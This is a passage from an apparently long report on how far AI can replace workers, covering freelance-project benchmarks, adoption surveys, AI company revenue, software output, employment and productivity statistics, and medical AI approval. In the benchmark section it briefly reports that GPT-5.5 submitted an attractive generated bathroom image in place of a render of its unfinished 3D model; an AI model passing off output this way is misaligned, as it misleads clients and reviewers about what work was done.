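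The AI fitted in easily because the interview was already a separate step. The interview covered a fairly standard set of topics and produced a record for a recruiter to read, so nobody later in the process had to work differently. But interviewing is only one part of a recruiter's job, and these were entry-level positions that a firm fills in large numbers. The trial is therefore strong evidence that AI can replace people in a well-defined step of a process, but weaker evidence that it could replace a recruiter.

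*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers far more kinds of work but takes place outside any firm. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built the test from 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the brief, the files the freelancer worked from and the finished result. The projects took 29 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5 hours, and the freelancers charged about $144,000 in total.

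An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to produce everything the client ordered. Three trained people then decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| When published | Best AI | Projects passed, out of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% |
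| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% |

The latest figure comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the ranking of 10 November. The best score has doubled about every three months, but it can double only once more without exceeding 100%.

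Claude Fable 5.2 is far ahead of every other model on Scale Labs' public ranking, the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%, one project ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which came third with 20.8%. Claude Fable 5.1, the previous version of the winner, scored 17.9%. The RLI gives no margins of error, but sampling alone would put the leader's score within about six points either way, so chance can't explain its lead. Other companies may catch up quickly, as they have with earlier advances. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of long professional workflows, the best model passed 45.9% of tasks, and models from three other companies passed between 42% and 44%.

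Part of the rise in the Remote Labor Index comes from a better set-up. The original agents could spend up to $30 on each project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the July tests allowed $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. The agents also had more than 30 professional programs, a powerful graphics chip when needed and a second AI that criticised the work until it passed. A customer who pasted the same brief into a chat window shouldn't expect the same success rate. Somebody has to build the set-up, so even this test of replacement includes some integration work.

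A passing score also doesn't guarantee a saving. Suppose a buyer tries the AI first and hires a freelancer only if it fails. The buyer saves money on average if

*A < qF*,

where *A* is the cost of the AI's attempt, *q* is the chance that it passes and *F* is the freelancer's price. If the attempt costs $150 and the AI passes 41.3% of the time, the freelancer's price has to be above about $363. The average project in the index cost $633, but the median cost only $200. The $150 was a limit that most projects didn't reach, so the real threshold is probably lower. But the AI may also pass fewer of the expensive projects. The six that Manus completed in 2025 had earned their freelancers $287 on average, less than half the overall average.

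Judges in this test took only about 11 minutes to check each project. But they could compare it with a professional's version of the same work, which a client who has just ordered a floor plan doesn't have.

The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and tuned it until its overall pass rate on earlier models matched that of human judges. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of one made from its 3D model, which was crude and unfinished. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI is still weak at operating 3D software. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a firm choose between AI products, but the firm couldn't rely on it to approve the work.

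### Single documents and whole projects

AI looks much better on OpenAI's GDPval. Its tasks usually require a single deliverable, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Experts constructed them for 44 occupations in nine sectors (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, *How Organizations Use AI*, 2026). People who work in the same occupation compare the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI published the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half the comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

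These are OpenAI's own figures for its own models, but the gap between them and the Remote Labor Index results is too large for that to explain. In autumn 2025 the best AI tied or won almost half the comparisons on GDPval but completed only one in 40 of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Before July 2026, OpenAI had already reported 83% on GDPval, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was still about 4%.

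One reason is that the tests cover different work. GDPval mostly contains the documents that office workers produce, and language models are good at those. Freelancers also make 3D models, animations and building plans, which require an AI to operate specialised programs and judge what it sees. In 2025, the few projects AI completed were mostly sound effects, logos, reports and collections of data. The index may also undervalue AI because it leaves out some programming work that the judges couldn't easily inspect.

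A project also fails if any important part is wrong, so small weaknesses compound across its parts as they do over the steps of a task. An order with five parts, each with an independent 83% chance of being good enough, has only a 39% chance of passing. The parts also have to match each other. Mazeika and colleagues found inconsistencies in about 15% of the AI's submissions, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next. About 36% were incomplete, including an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes, and 18% had corrupt or unusable files. A person would have caught many of these faults by opening the file. Agents often didn't check their work, which is probably why adding a second AI to criticise it helped.

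The length of a project seems to matter much less. METR's time horizons assume that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, and that holds fairly well for software. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were no lower for projects that took people longer. AI took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but it failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. So an AI with a longer time horizon in software won't necessarily be able to replace more kinds of worker.

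A whole freelance project is also simpler than a job. The brief contains everything the worker needs, and the Remote Labor Index excludes work that involves talking to the client or teamwork. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index, GDPval and a similar test. They expect progress on all three to come with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for even high scores to mean that AI could do an entire profession.

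A more recent test supports them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index. The test reflects one small employer's standard, but much of Epoch's work is research and writing, which should suit language models better than architecture does.

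If a drop-in replacement spreads quickly anywhere, freelance work is a likely place. Clients already write instructions for a stranger and receive finished files, so switching to an AI changes little for them. A score of 41% isn't yet high enough for most clients to stop hiring freelancers, but it makes trying the AI first worthwhile for some work.

### Changes that a trial can't capture

A trial inside a firm can miss changes that affect everyone there. The Copilot trial compared workers who had the tool with colleagues in the same firm who didn't. If Copilot had led a firm to cancel half its meetings, both groups would have spent less time in meetings, and the researchers would have measured no effect. The trial also lasted only six months, which is short for a reorganisation. A similar trial of electric motors in 1900, with motors on half the machines in a mill, would have missed the later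 gains from rearranging the whole mill.

Researchers could randomly assign entire firms instead, but they would need many firms and several years. Few managers would agree to go without the tool while their competitors used it. The AI would also be badly out of date by the time the results came in. The Copilot trial ended in October 2024 and the paper came out the following April, and even six months is a long time in AI.

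Competition between firms is even harder to include in a trial. If AI lets one translation agency cut its prices by 30%, its rivals may have to adopt AI or lose customers, even if they had planned to wait. A trial that randomly gives AI to some workers within one agency can measure how much faster they translate. It can't measure this competitive pressure, which affects workers with and without AI equally. Competition could therefore make AI spread faster than the trials suggest, but these experiments can't show by how much.

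## How fast generative AI is being taken up

The trials in the previous section took place inside firms that had agreed to test a tool, so they couldn't show how many people across a country use AI at work or how fast that number is rising. Researchers estimate this from surveys, AI companies' usage records and revenue. These sources measure different things, so a forecaster who uses only one can make AI adoption look either very fast or quite ordinary.

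### How many workers use it

Every quarter since mid-2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming have asked a nationally representative sample of employed American adults, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* reports that 33% said yes in the third quarter of 2024 and 45% in the second quarter of 2026. The share fell to 31% at the end of 2024 and has since risen by about two or three points a quarter. Their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, shows that use for any purpose rose from 45% of working-age adults to 62%.

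The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) put work use in August 2024 at 28%, but the same economists' series now shows 33% for that quarter. Comparing the latest figure with the original one therefore gives a rise of 17 points instead of 12. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports a Gallup poll from the second quarter of 2026 in which 52% of American workers used AI in their role. But Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* lists a survey by Hartley and colleagues in which use at work had fallen.

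The result depends even more on what counts as use. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers in May and June 2025. About 64% had ever used generative AI, 52% had used it for work and 37% had used it in the previous week. In the Gallup poll, the share falls from 52% to 30% when only people who use AI at least a few times a week are counted, and to 15% when only daily users are counted.

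Adoption looks more modest when measured by hours of use. According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on the same economists' survey, the share of employed Americans who had used generative AI for work in the previous week rose from 28% to 39% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The share of all work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. If these users work typical hours, the average user's share of working time spent using AI rose from 14.5% to 16%, or from 5.8 to 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week. New users account for roughly three quarters of the growth in hours, though existing users are also using AI more heavily, as the blog concludes.

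Uptake is also uneven among people with similar jobs. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls current adoption "widespread but shallow" because AI is used in many occupations, but by fewer than half of the workers in most of them. Two accountants with similar duties can buy the same model, so a missing ability can't easily explain why only one of them uses it. In the Copilot trial, uptake also varied widely between firms with identical software.

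AI seems to have spread more evenly across education levels than the internet did. Watanabe compared 16 European countries at similar levels of overall use. The typical gap in use between the most and least educated people was 29 percentage points for AI in 2025 and 56 points for the internet in the 2000s. Some of the difference comes from changes in how educated the population is. When Watanabe adjusted for this, which was possible in only seven or eight countries, the gap for AI was about 10 or 11 points smaller than the gap for the internet.

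### Starting the clock in 2019 or 2022

The best-documented comparison is with internet use at work. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* reports that 16% of employed Americans used the internet at work in 1997, 26% in 2000 and 42% in 2001. Esposito and Zhang count from the internet's commercial opening in 1995 and from GPT-2 in 2019. By that count, AI took seven years to reach 45% of workers, about as long as the internet took to reach that level. Bick, Blandin and Deming count from ChatGPT in 2022 instead, which makes AI's spread about twice as fast as the internet's.

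Esposito and Zhang chose GPT-2 because they try to compare technologies at the same stage. They divide each technology's history into a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. For computing, these are the microprocessor of 1971, the first mass-market personal computers of 1977 and the IBM PC of 1981. In their scheme, GPT-2 corresponds to the personal computers of 1977 and ChatGPT to the IBM PC.

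That works fairly well for computers but less well for the internet. GPT-2's users were mainly researchers and programmers, and the internet had many such users in universities long before 1995. Counting from 1983, as Fink and colleagues do, the internet took 18 years to reach 42% of workers. ChatGPT is the better starting point for forecasting how fast a missing capability would spread, because it was the first version an ordinary office worker could readily use.

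The internet figures also have problems. The 42% for 2001 comes from NTIA's *The Digital Workplace*, a US Commerce Department report, and covers only workers aged 25 and over. For all workers aged 16 and over, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005) gives 38% in 2001 and 42% in 2003. Esposito and Zhang use 42% for both years, so internet use appears flat when it rose by more than three points. The Bureau's table also implies about 40% in 2001 and 44% in 2003 for workers aged 20 to 64, the closest match to the AI survey, which covers ages 18 to 64. The government also changed the wording of its question between surveys, which may explain part of the rise from 26% to 42% in 13 months.

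| At work in the United States | When it reached roughly 45% | Years since first usable product | Years since mass-market product | Average yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 2026 | 7 (GPT-2) | 3.5 (ChatGPT) | 6.8 points, from 33% in 2024 to 45% in 2026 |
| Internet | 2001 to 2003 | 6 to 8.5 (commercial opening) | 6 to 8.5 (commercial opening) | 6.6 points, from 16% in 1997 to 42% in 2001 |
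| Personal computer | 1993 | 16 (first mass-market PCs) | 12 (IBM PC) | 2.3 points, from 25% in 1984 to 46% in 1993 |

AI has spread faster than the personal computer by either way of counting the years. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI*, a summary of the survey's early results, described AI's 28% adoption after two years as similar to the computer's 25% after three. By the time the economists who run the survey published *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* in a journal in 2026, they had concluded that AI was spreading faster at work.

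Yearly gains in adoption don't depend on the choice of starting date. Since 2024, the share of workers using AI has risen about as fast as the share using the internet did in the late 1990s, and about three times as fast as the share using personal computers did. This comparison slightly overstates AI's relative speed, because an S-shaped adoption curve is steepest near the middle and the AI figures cover a part of the curve closer to it.

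AI's lead over the internet comes mostly from its start, when it reached a third of workers in less than two years. Cheap copying and cloud delivery should produce this pattern because they remove the wait for equipment. Curious people with an obvious use for AI could begin at once. Everyone else still had to find a reason to use it, and that seems to take about as long as it did with the internet. In the formula for the S-shaped curve, AI started with a large advantage in *a*, the date, but has so far shown little advantage in *b*, the speed.

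### Why fewer firms than workers report using AI

The US Census Bureau surveys firms rather than workers. According to Esposito and Zhang, 3.7% of American employers used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10% did in October 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, such as marketing or accounting. The share was 17% under the new question and reached 24% by October 2026.

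If the two series were joined, firms' use would appear to grow about 6.5-fold in three years, but much of that increase comes from the change of question. Use grew 2.7-fold under the old question and 1.4-fold under the new one. Multiplying these gives growth of about 3.8-fold, assuming both questions would have shown the same trend.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports a Census figure of about 18% of firms using AI at the end of 2025 and another figure of about 41% of workers. Part of the difference arises because most firms are very small. According to the trade publication TechInformed, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but only 26.6% of employment. If 17% of these small firms and 37% of larger ones used AI, 18% of all firms would use it, and they would employ 32% of workers. Both results match Census figures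 from around the end of 2025. TechInformed also cites a much higher employment-weighted estimate of 78%, so surveys of firms disagree with each other too.

Firm size can't explain the whole gap. In the same Census survey, firms that reported any worker using AI in their tasks employed 41% of workers. But in Bick and colleagues' online survey, about 41% of workers said they used generative AI themselves. Both figures could be right only if nearly everybody at those firms used AI and nobody anywhere else did. The Census survey leaves out government, where many people work at desks, and an online panel may attract people who like new technology. Even so, many employers probably don't know that some of their staff use AI.

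Workers' use of AI runs ahead of firms' use because workers can try a chatbot long before a legal or security team has approved one. In Gallup's results for the second quarter of 2026, 52% of employees used AI in their own role, while 47% said their organisation had brought in AI tools and one in five didn't know whether it had. A manager who fills in a survey for a firm of 5,000 people can't know whether each of them uses AI on their phone.

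### Records from one product

Usage records don't rely on people's memories. Chatterji and colleagues studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations, using the accounts of customers that joined between January 2024 and March 2026. Three of the paper's five authors work for OpenAI, and the other two were paid contractors on the project. Outsiders can't check the records, and the paper reports growth relative to June 2025 without giving the totals.

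The volume of text the product generated, measured in tokens, grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew about fourfold among firms that had adopted the product by June 2025, so they accounted for about half of the total growth and new customers for the rest. Growth in use sped up sharply in early 2026 among both old and new customers. If firms had only been learning with experience, their use would have sped up at different times, depending on when they joined. The researchers infer that something affected all customers at once, but they don't identify it. A better model reaching everyone together would fit, and would be the kind of change this report is about.

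In the nine months when tokens grew sevenfold, the share of American workers using generative AI for their jobs grew only from 35% to 43%. The gap is partly because newer models often write more for the same request, which makes tokens a poor measure of work done. One product's customer base can also grow faster than the market, and this product's customers are unusual.

Among American public companies, the median adopter had revenue of $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with $210 million and 424 for the median non-adopter. Adopters also spent about eleven times as much on research and development, roughly in proportion to their revenue. But they had invested more in research per employee by 2021, before the product existed. Adoption was even more strongly associated with past spending on administration, sales and training, which the researchers treat as a sign of how well a firm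 is organised. Firms that had already built up complements adopted first, as they did with earlier technologies.

Large firms were more likely to buy the product but used it less per employee. Junior staff were the heaviest users, sending eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while executives sent fewer. But better-organised firms may simply be the ones that buy software from the market leader, and some of the "non-adopters" may have been using a rival's AI. The records leave out personal accounts, OpenAI's cheaper business plans, and programs that call its models directly. A firm that cancels its subscription also drops out of the data.

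Usage records and surveys can give very different estimates of AI use at the same firm. Suppose a company with 2,500 employees pays for 1,000 licences. In a typical week, 370 of the licence holders use their licences, close to the rate in the Copilot trial, and another 300 employees use a chatbot on their own accounts.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of firms | One firm that uses AI | How many employees use it |
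| Survey of workers | 670 users, or 27% of staff | How much work each one does with it |
| Provider's usage records | 370 active users | The 300 people on personal accounts |
| Provider's revenue | 1,000 paid licences | The 630 that nobody used that week |

Licence counts can misstate how widely AI is used because they include idle licences and miss staff who use personal accounts, and these errors may not cancel out. A firm with many idle licences and many staff on personal accounts has probably bought the wrong product, or bought a good one without telling staff what it is for.

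### Coding agents and revenue

AI has spread fastest in programming. Anthropic opened its coding agent, Claude Code, to the general public in May 2025, and said that six months later it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. This revenue comes from relatively few people. In the Gallup poll, 16% of the people who used AI at work, or about 8% of all workers, used it for help with coding. A coding agent may work for hours at a time, so a few heavy users can bring in a lot of money.

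AI companies usually give their revenue as a run rate, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, according to Amodei. It was above $65 billion by the end of July, according to one unnamed person cited in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026).

OpenAI's finance chief said that its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. Press reports based on unnamed sources put it above $40 billion in mid-August 2026, and Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put it close to $70 billion by late September. Such a rise in about seven weeks would be unusually fast even for this industry, so the reports may be counting different things, or the August figure may already have been out of date. None of these figures is audited, and annualised revenue extrapolates one good month to a full year.

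If these figures are roughly right, they weaken Patel's argument from low revenue. The two companies together would now be earning $135 billion a year, which would cut the earlier estimate of the ratio of knowledge workers' wages to AI revenue from about 670 to about 150. If the ratio can fall more than fourfold within a year, its size is weak evidence of what AI can't do.

AI revenue has grown much faster than the number of users. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose more than sixfold in seven months, while the share of American workers using AI for their jobs rose by only about five points between late 2025 and mid-2026. Most of the extra revenue must have come from existing AI users who began using much more of it, or from firms switching suppliers. AI therefore appears to be spreading much faster when measured by spending than by the share of workers using it, which is growing about as fast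 as internet use did.

### Use inside the AI companies

The companies that build AI are probably its most intensive users. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Electricity took about 30 years to go from 5% to 78% of the power in American factories. This comparison exaggerates AI's relative speed, because it compares one enthusiastic firm with an entire industry, and some individual factories must have converted within a few years. Anthropic also makes the tool, so its staff needed no contract with an outside supplier or security review of one.

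The share of code attributed to AI depends heavily on how it is counted, as Google's figures show. In June 2024 its research blog reported that AI helped complete about half of the characters in the company's code. That October its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. By April 2025 he put the share at well over 30%. These companies also have an interest in reporting high numbers because they sell coding tools. Even an accurate share would be a poor measure of how much faster a company works, as Amodei's estimate for Anthropic showed.

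AI Futures Project's argument that the fastest adopters matter most applies especially to the leading AI companies. If AI helps them build the next model sooner, their customers also get better models sooner. These companies employ so few people that their workers would hardly show up in a national survey.

The argument's strength depends on how much research speeds up. A company that takes twelve months to develop each model would take ten if its research went 20% faster, so in five years it would produce six models instead of five. That helps, but it wouldn't transform the economy before other firms had time to adopt AI. If research went three times as fast, a new model would arrive every four months, and a hospital that takes a year to approve a tool would approve one that was three generations old.

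A threefold speed-up would require more than faster coding. Researchers also have to run experiments, which use the same scarce chips that serve customers, and decide which results to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers learn from a product's users, but this matters less for programming because an AI company's own programmers are users. Fast uptake inside these companies is therefore better evidence of how an unlock would spread among programmers than among nurses or accountants.

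## What output and employment statistics show

Programmers at AI companies may hand over most of their coding to AI within a year or two, but a new AI capability changes the economy only if firms use it to produce more or better things, or the same things with fewer people. Software is the best place to check whether this has begun, because public records cover many programs from the first line of code to their use by customers.

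### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; agents that work alongside a programmer; and agents that work on a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three, as a multiple of what developers produced before.

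| Stage | Output after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. The release figure leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases. Some of the rise in commits may reflect people trying new tools when they are busy, since developers who took up Docker, a programming tool without AI, made 23% more commits.

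The gain shrinks because people still have to review the changes, test the program and decide that it is ready. Demirer and colleagues treat each stage as a combination of the work arriving from the stage before and the human effort at that stage. With the values that best fit autocomplete, the output of a stage is roughly

*Y = (0.75U⁻³ + 0.25H⁻³)^(−1/3)*,

where *U* is the work arriving, *H* is the human effort, and both equal 1 before AI. If *U* triples and *H* stays the same, *Y* rises by 53%. However large *U* becomes, *Y* can't rise by more than 59%. But if something also doubled what people could do at that stage, tripling *U* would make *Y* about 2.6 times as large.

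The researchers call this model highly stylised, and it underestimated what agents achieved at the middle stages, probably because agents do some of the work there too. Still, it shows how a missing capability could matter in software, where an AI that was good at reviewing and testing might add more than one that wrote code faster.

The gain shrinks again when software reaches its users. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new Chrome extensions more than doubled. But the ratings or downloads that each month's new products collected in their first three months did not rise in any of the app stores the researchers examined. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

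Demirer and colleagues may slightly overstate their case when they conclude that the extra apps mostly aren't reaching people. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number with a modest audience still rises by a third. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that firms write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

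### A company that set out to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a customer-support software company with nearly ideal conditions for AI adoption. The company gives its programmers AI tools with no spending limit, and in June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year.

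Among the 802 developers in the researchers' records, the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise came from changes that affected the whole company. To exclude those changes, the researchers compared each developer with colleagues in the same month and estimated that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14% to 18%, neither statistically significant, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

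Pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by checking less by hand. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes, so quality probably didn't collapse. But the study has no data on outages or on how hard the new code will be to maintain. Under the delegation rule described earlier, checking less is sensible only if the mistakes that get through do little enough harm, and the company may not know yet whether they do.

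Adopting AI also raised submissions much more in newer code, by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the only reason. Most large firms have a lot of old code, so they would probably gain less than this company did. Even this company took ten months to double its number of submissions, and nobody measured what the extra code was worth to customers.

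### Saved time that doesn't become output

When AI saves workers time, they may not use it to produce more. Suh and Oh asked Korean workers how AI had changed the hours they spent on particular tasks, and how much they now produced, with their earlier output set at 100. People who had used AI in the previous week reported working 3.8% less, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, which is practically zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly used the saved time to make their workday easier.

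These are people's own estimates, and the programmers in METR's first trial were badly wrong about their own speed. Random errors in both answers would also push the correlation toward zero, so the survey could have missed a modest link. But the explanation is plausible, because an employee who finishes a report early has little reason to say so unless the firm changes the workload or the pay. AI could spread to every desk and work well without adding to recorded output.

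### What payroll figures can rule out

If AI let firms produce the same amount with fewer people, employment figures might show it. Esposito and Zhang test this with a model of the economy. Both work at micro1, an AI-training company, so they have an interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* compares three cases in a model where AI becomes 50% more efficient and starting a new project takes less of a founder's effort. In the model, established firms can cut working hours immediately but need time to find customers for more output.

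| Case | Largest fall in paid hours | Hours recover after |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden gain, firms expand slowly | 4.58% | About 3 years |
| Gain spread over seven years, firms expand slowly | 0.23% | About 7 years |
| Sudden gain, firms expand at once | 0.07% | About 4 years |

The United States has roughly 160 million payroll jobs, so a 4.58% fall would mean losing more than 7 million. A loss that large would be obvious, and it hasn't happened. A 0.23% fall would mean losing about 370,000 jobs, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in employment over several years. Esposito and Zhang also compared 72 industries up to early 2026. Established workplaces in industries where language models could help with more of the work lost slightly more jobs than average, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

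The payroll data therefore rule out the first case but can't distinguish the second from AI having no effect on employment, as Esposito and Zhang acknowledge. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that firms expand slowly. If they could sell more immediately, even a sudden gain would not show up in the data. A much smaller sudden gain might not show up either.

"Sudden" in this model means that every firm can use the improvement immediately. A remarkable 2023 invention that other firms were taking seven years to adopt would count as the slow case. The test is therefore evidence against a large gain having already spread everywhere at once, but it provides little evidence about whether a capability can arrive abruptly or how fast the next one will spread.

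### Young workers in exposed jobs

Esposito and Zhang expect a slow effect to show up first in the hiring of newcomers to exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), using records from ADP, an American payroll company, that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job losses.

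The gap came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it appeared where people use AI to automate tasks more than to assist with them. This is what one would expect from AI, but Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the original finding. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap remains after they allow for exposure to interest rates or leave out technology firms, and that it kept widening long after rates had peaked.

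The researchers' own caveats are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Their sample includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, which tend to be larger than average. They present the gap as an early warning and don't claim that AI caused it.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers or other groups. Both findings could be right. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead isn't counted in the exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. If so, AI may have changed which jobs young people get more than whether they get one. The evidence leans toward some effect on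 hiring, but I wouldn't put much weight on the 19% as a measure of AI's contribution.

### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. One explanation is the productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021. Firms that adopt a major new technology first spend time and money on training, software and new ways of working. Statistics record much of the cost of these investments but not the value of what they create, so measured productivity may dip before it rises.

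Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 a year, or $10 million in total. Five of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI. Recorded output drops to $9.5 million, so productivity appears to fall by 5%, even though the firm has developed a better way of working. Later the new arrangement raises output to $11 million, and measured productivity is 10% higher than at the start. If a quarter of the firms in an economy were in the first phase and an eighth were in the second, the losses and gains would cancel. National productivity would appear unchanged even though more than a third of firms were redesigning their work or had already done so.

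This explanation is hard to test because it fits almost any flat productivity figure. Productivity would also be flat if AI still lacked an ability that most jobs need, because firms would have little to reorganise around. Under the first explanation, productivity should rise once firms have adapted, whereas under the second it should stay flat until AI gains the ability. More detailed data could distinguish the two.

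| What to measure | If firms are slow to adapt | If AI still lacks an ability |
|---|---|---|
| Output at firms that have already reorganised | Rises well ahead of other firms | Stays flat there too |
| Effect of a better model on people who already use AI | Small at first, growing with practice | Appears soon after release |
| Work that people still do by hand | Tasks that AI could already do | Tasks that AI tries and fails |

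Software offers some conflicting evidence on the second row. Demirer and colleagues studied people who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on their commits levelled off under two early models, then rose sharply when a better one, Opus 4.5, came out. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose model didn't change, had no such rise. This suggests that better models mattered more than practice.

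He and colleagues instead found that most of each developer's gain grew with accumulated use. But a made-up release date, in a month with no new model, appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so their data can't separate the effect of better models from that of everything else that changed over those months. People who get more done may also simply use AI more. I think the evidence from software leans toward better models as the source of the gains, though it comes from enthusiasts in the occupation where AI works best.

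A stronger test would record which firms had reorganised before a much better model came out, then compare their gains with those of other firms. If both groups gained within months, the missing ability was the main obstacle and redesign hardly mattered. If only the reorganised firms gained, the new ability did help, but it would spread only as fast as other firms could reorganise. Payroll totals can't show this because they combine both kinds of firm. Researchers would need data on each firm's sales, its spending on training and redesign, and how its staff use their time.

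## Regulation, liability and withdrawal by the provider

A firm that has reorganised its work around an AI may still need permission to use it. In medicine and driving, regulators can keep a working system off the market, and in other fields a firm may hold back because it would have to pay for the system's mistakes. A firm can also lose an AI it already depends on, because a provider that runs the model in the cloud can switch it off for every customer at once.

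### Medical AI with and without approval

Epic's sepsis predictor reached hundreds of American hospitals without going through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. American law exempts some software that only advises doctors. In 2021 University of Michigan researchers published a check of the tool on about 38,500 stays at the university's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The tool raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 843 patients, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, and an alert was most likely to help those patients.

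Epic disputed the study's method. In 2022 it overhauled the tool and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. The original had been easy to spread partly because every hospital could install the same program, and local training reduces that advantage.

A company whose AI makes a diagnosis by itself needs the FDA's permission to sell it. If a similar device is already on sale, the company usually has to show that its own is about as safe and effective. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk gets a fuller review, and the riskiest devices normally need clinical trials. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist. Its maker had tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. It detected about 87% of those who had the disease and gave a correct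 negative result for about 90% of those who didn't.

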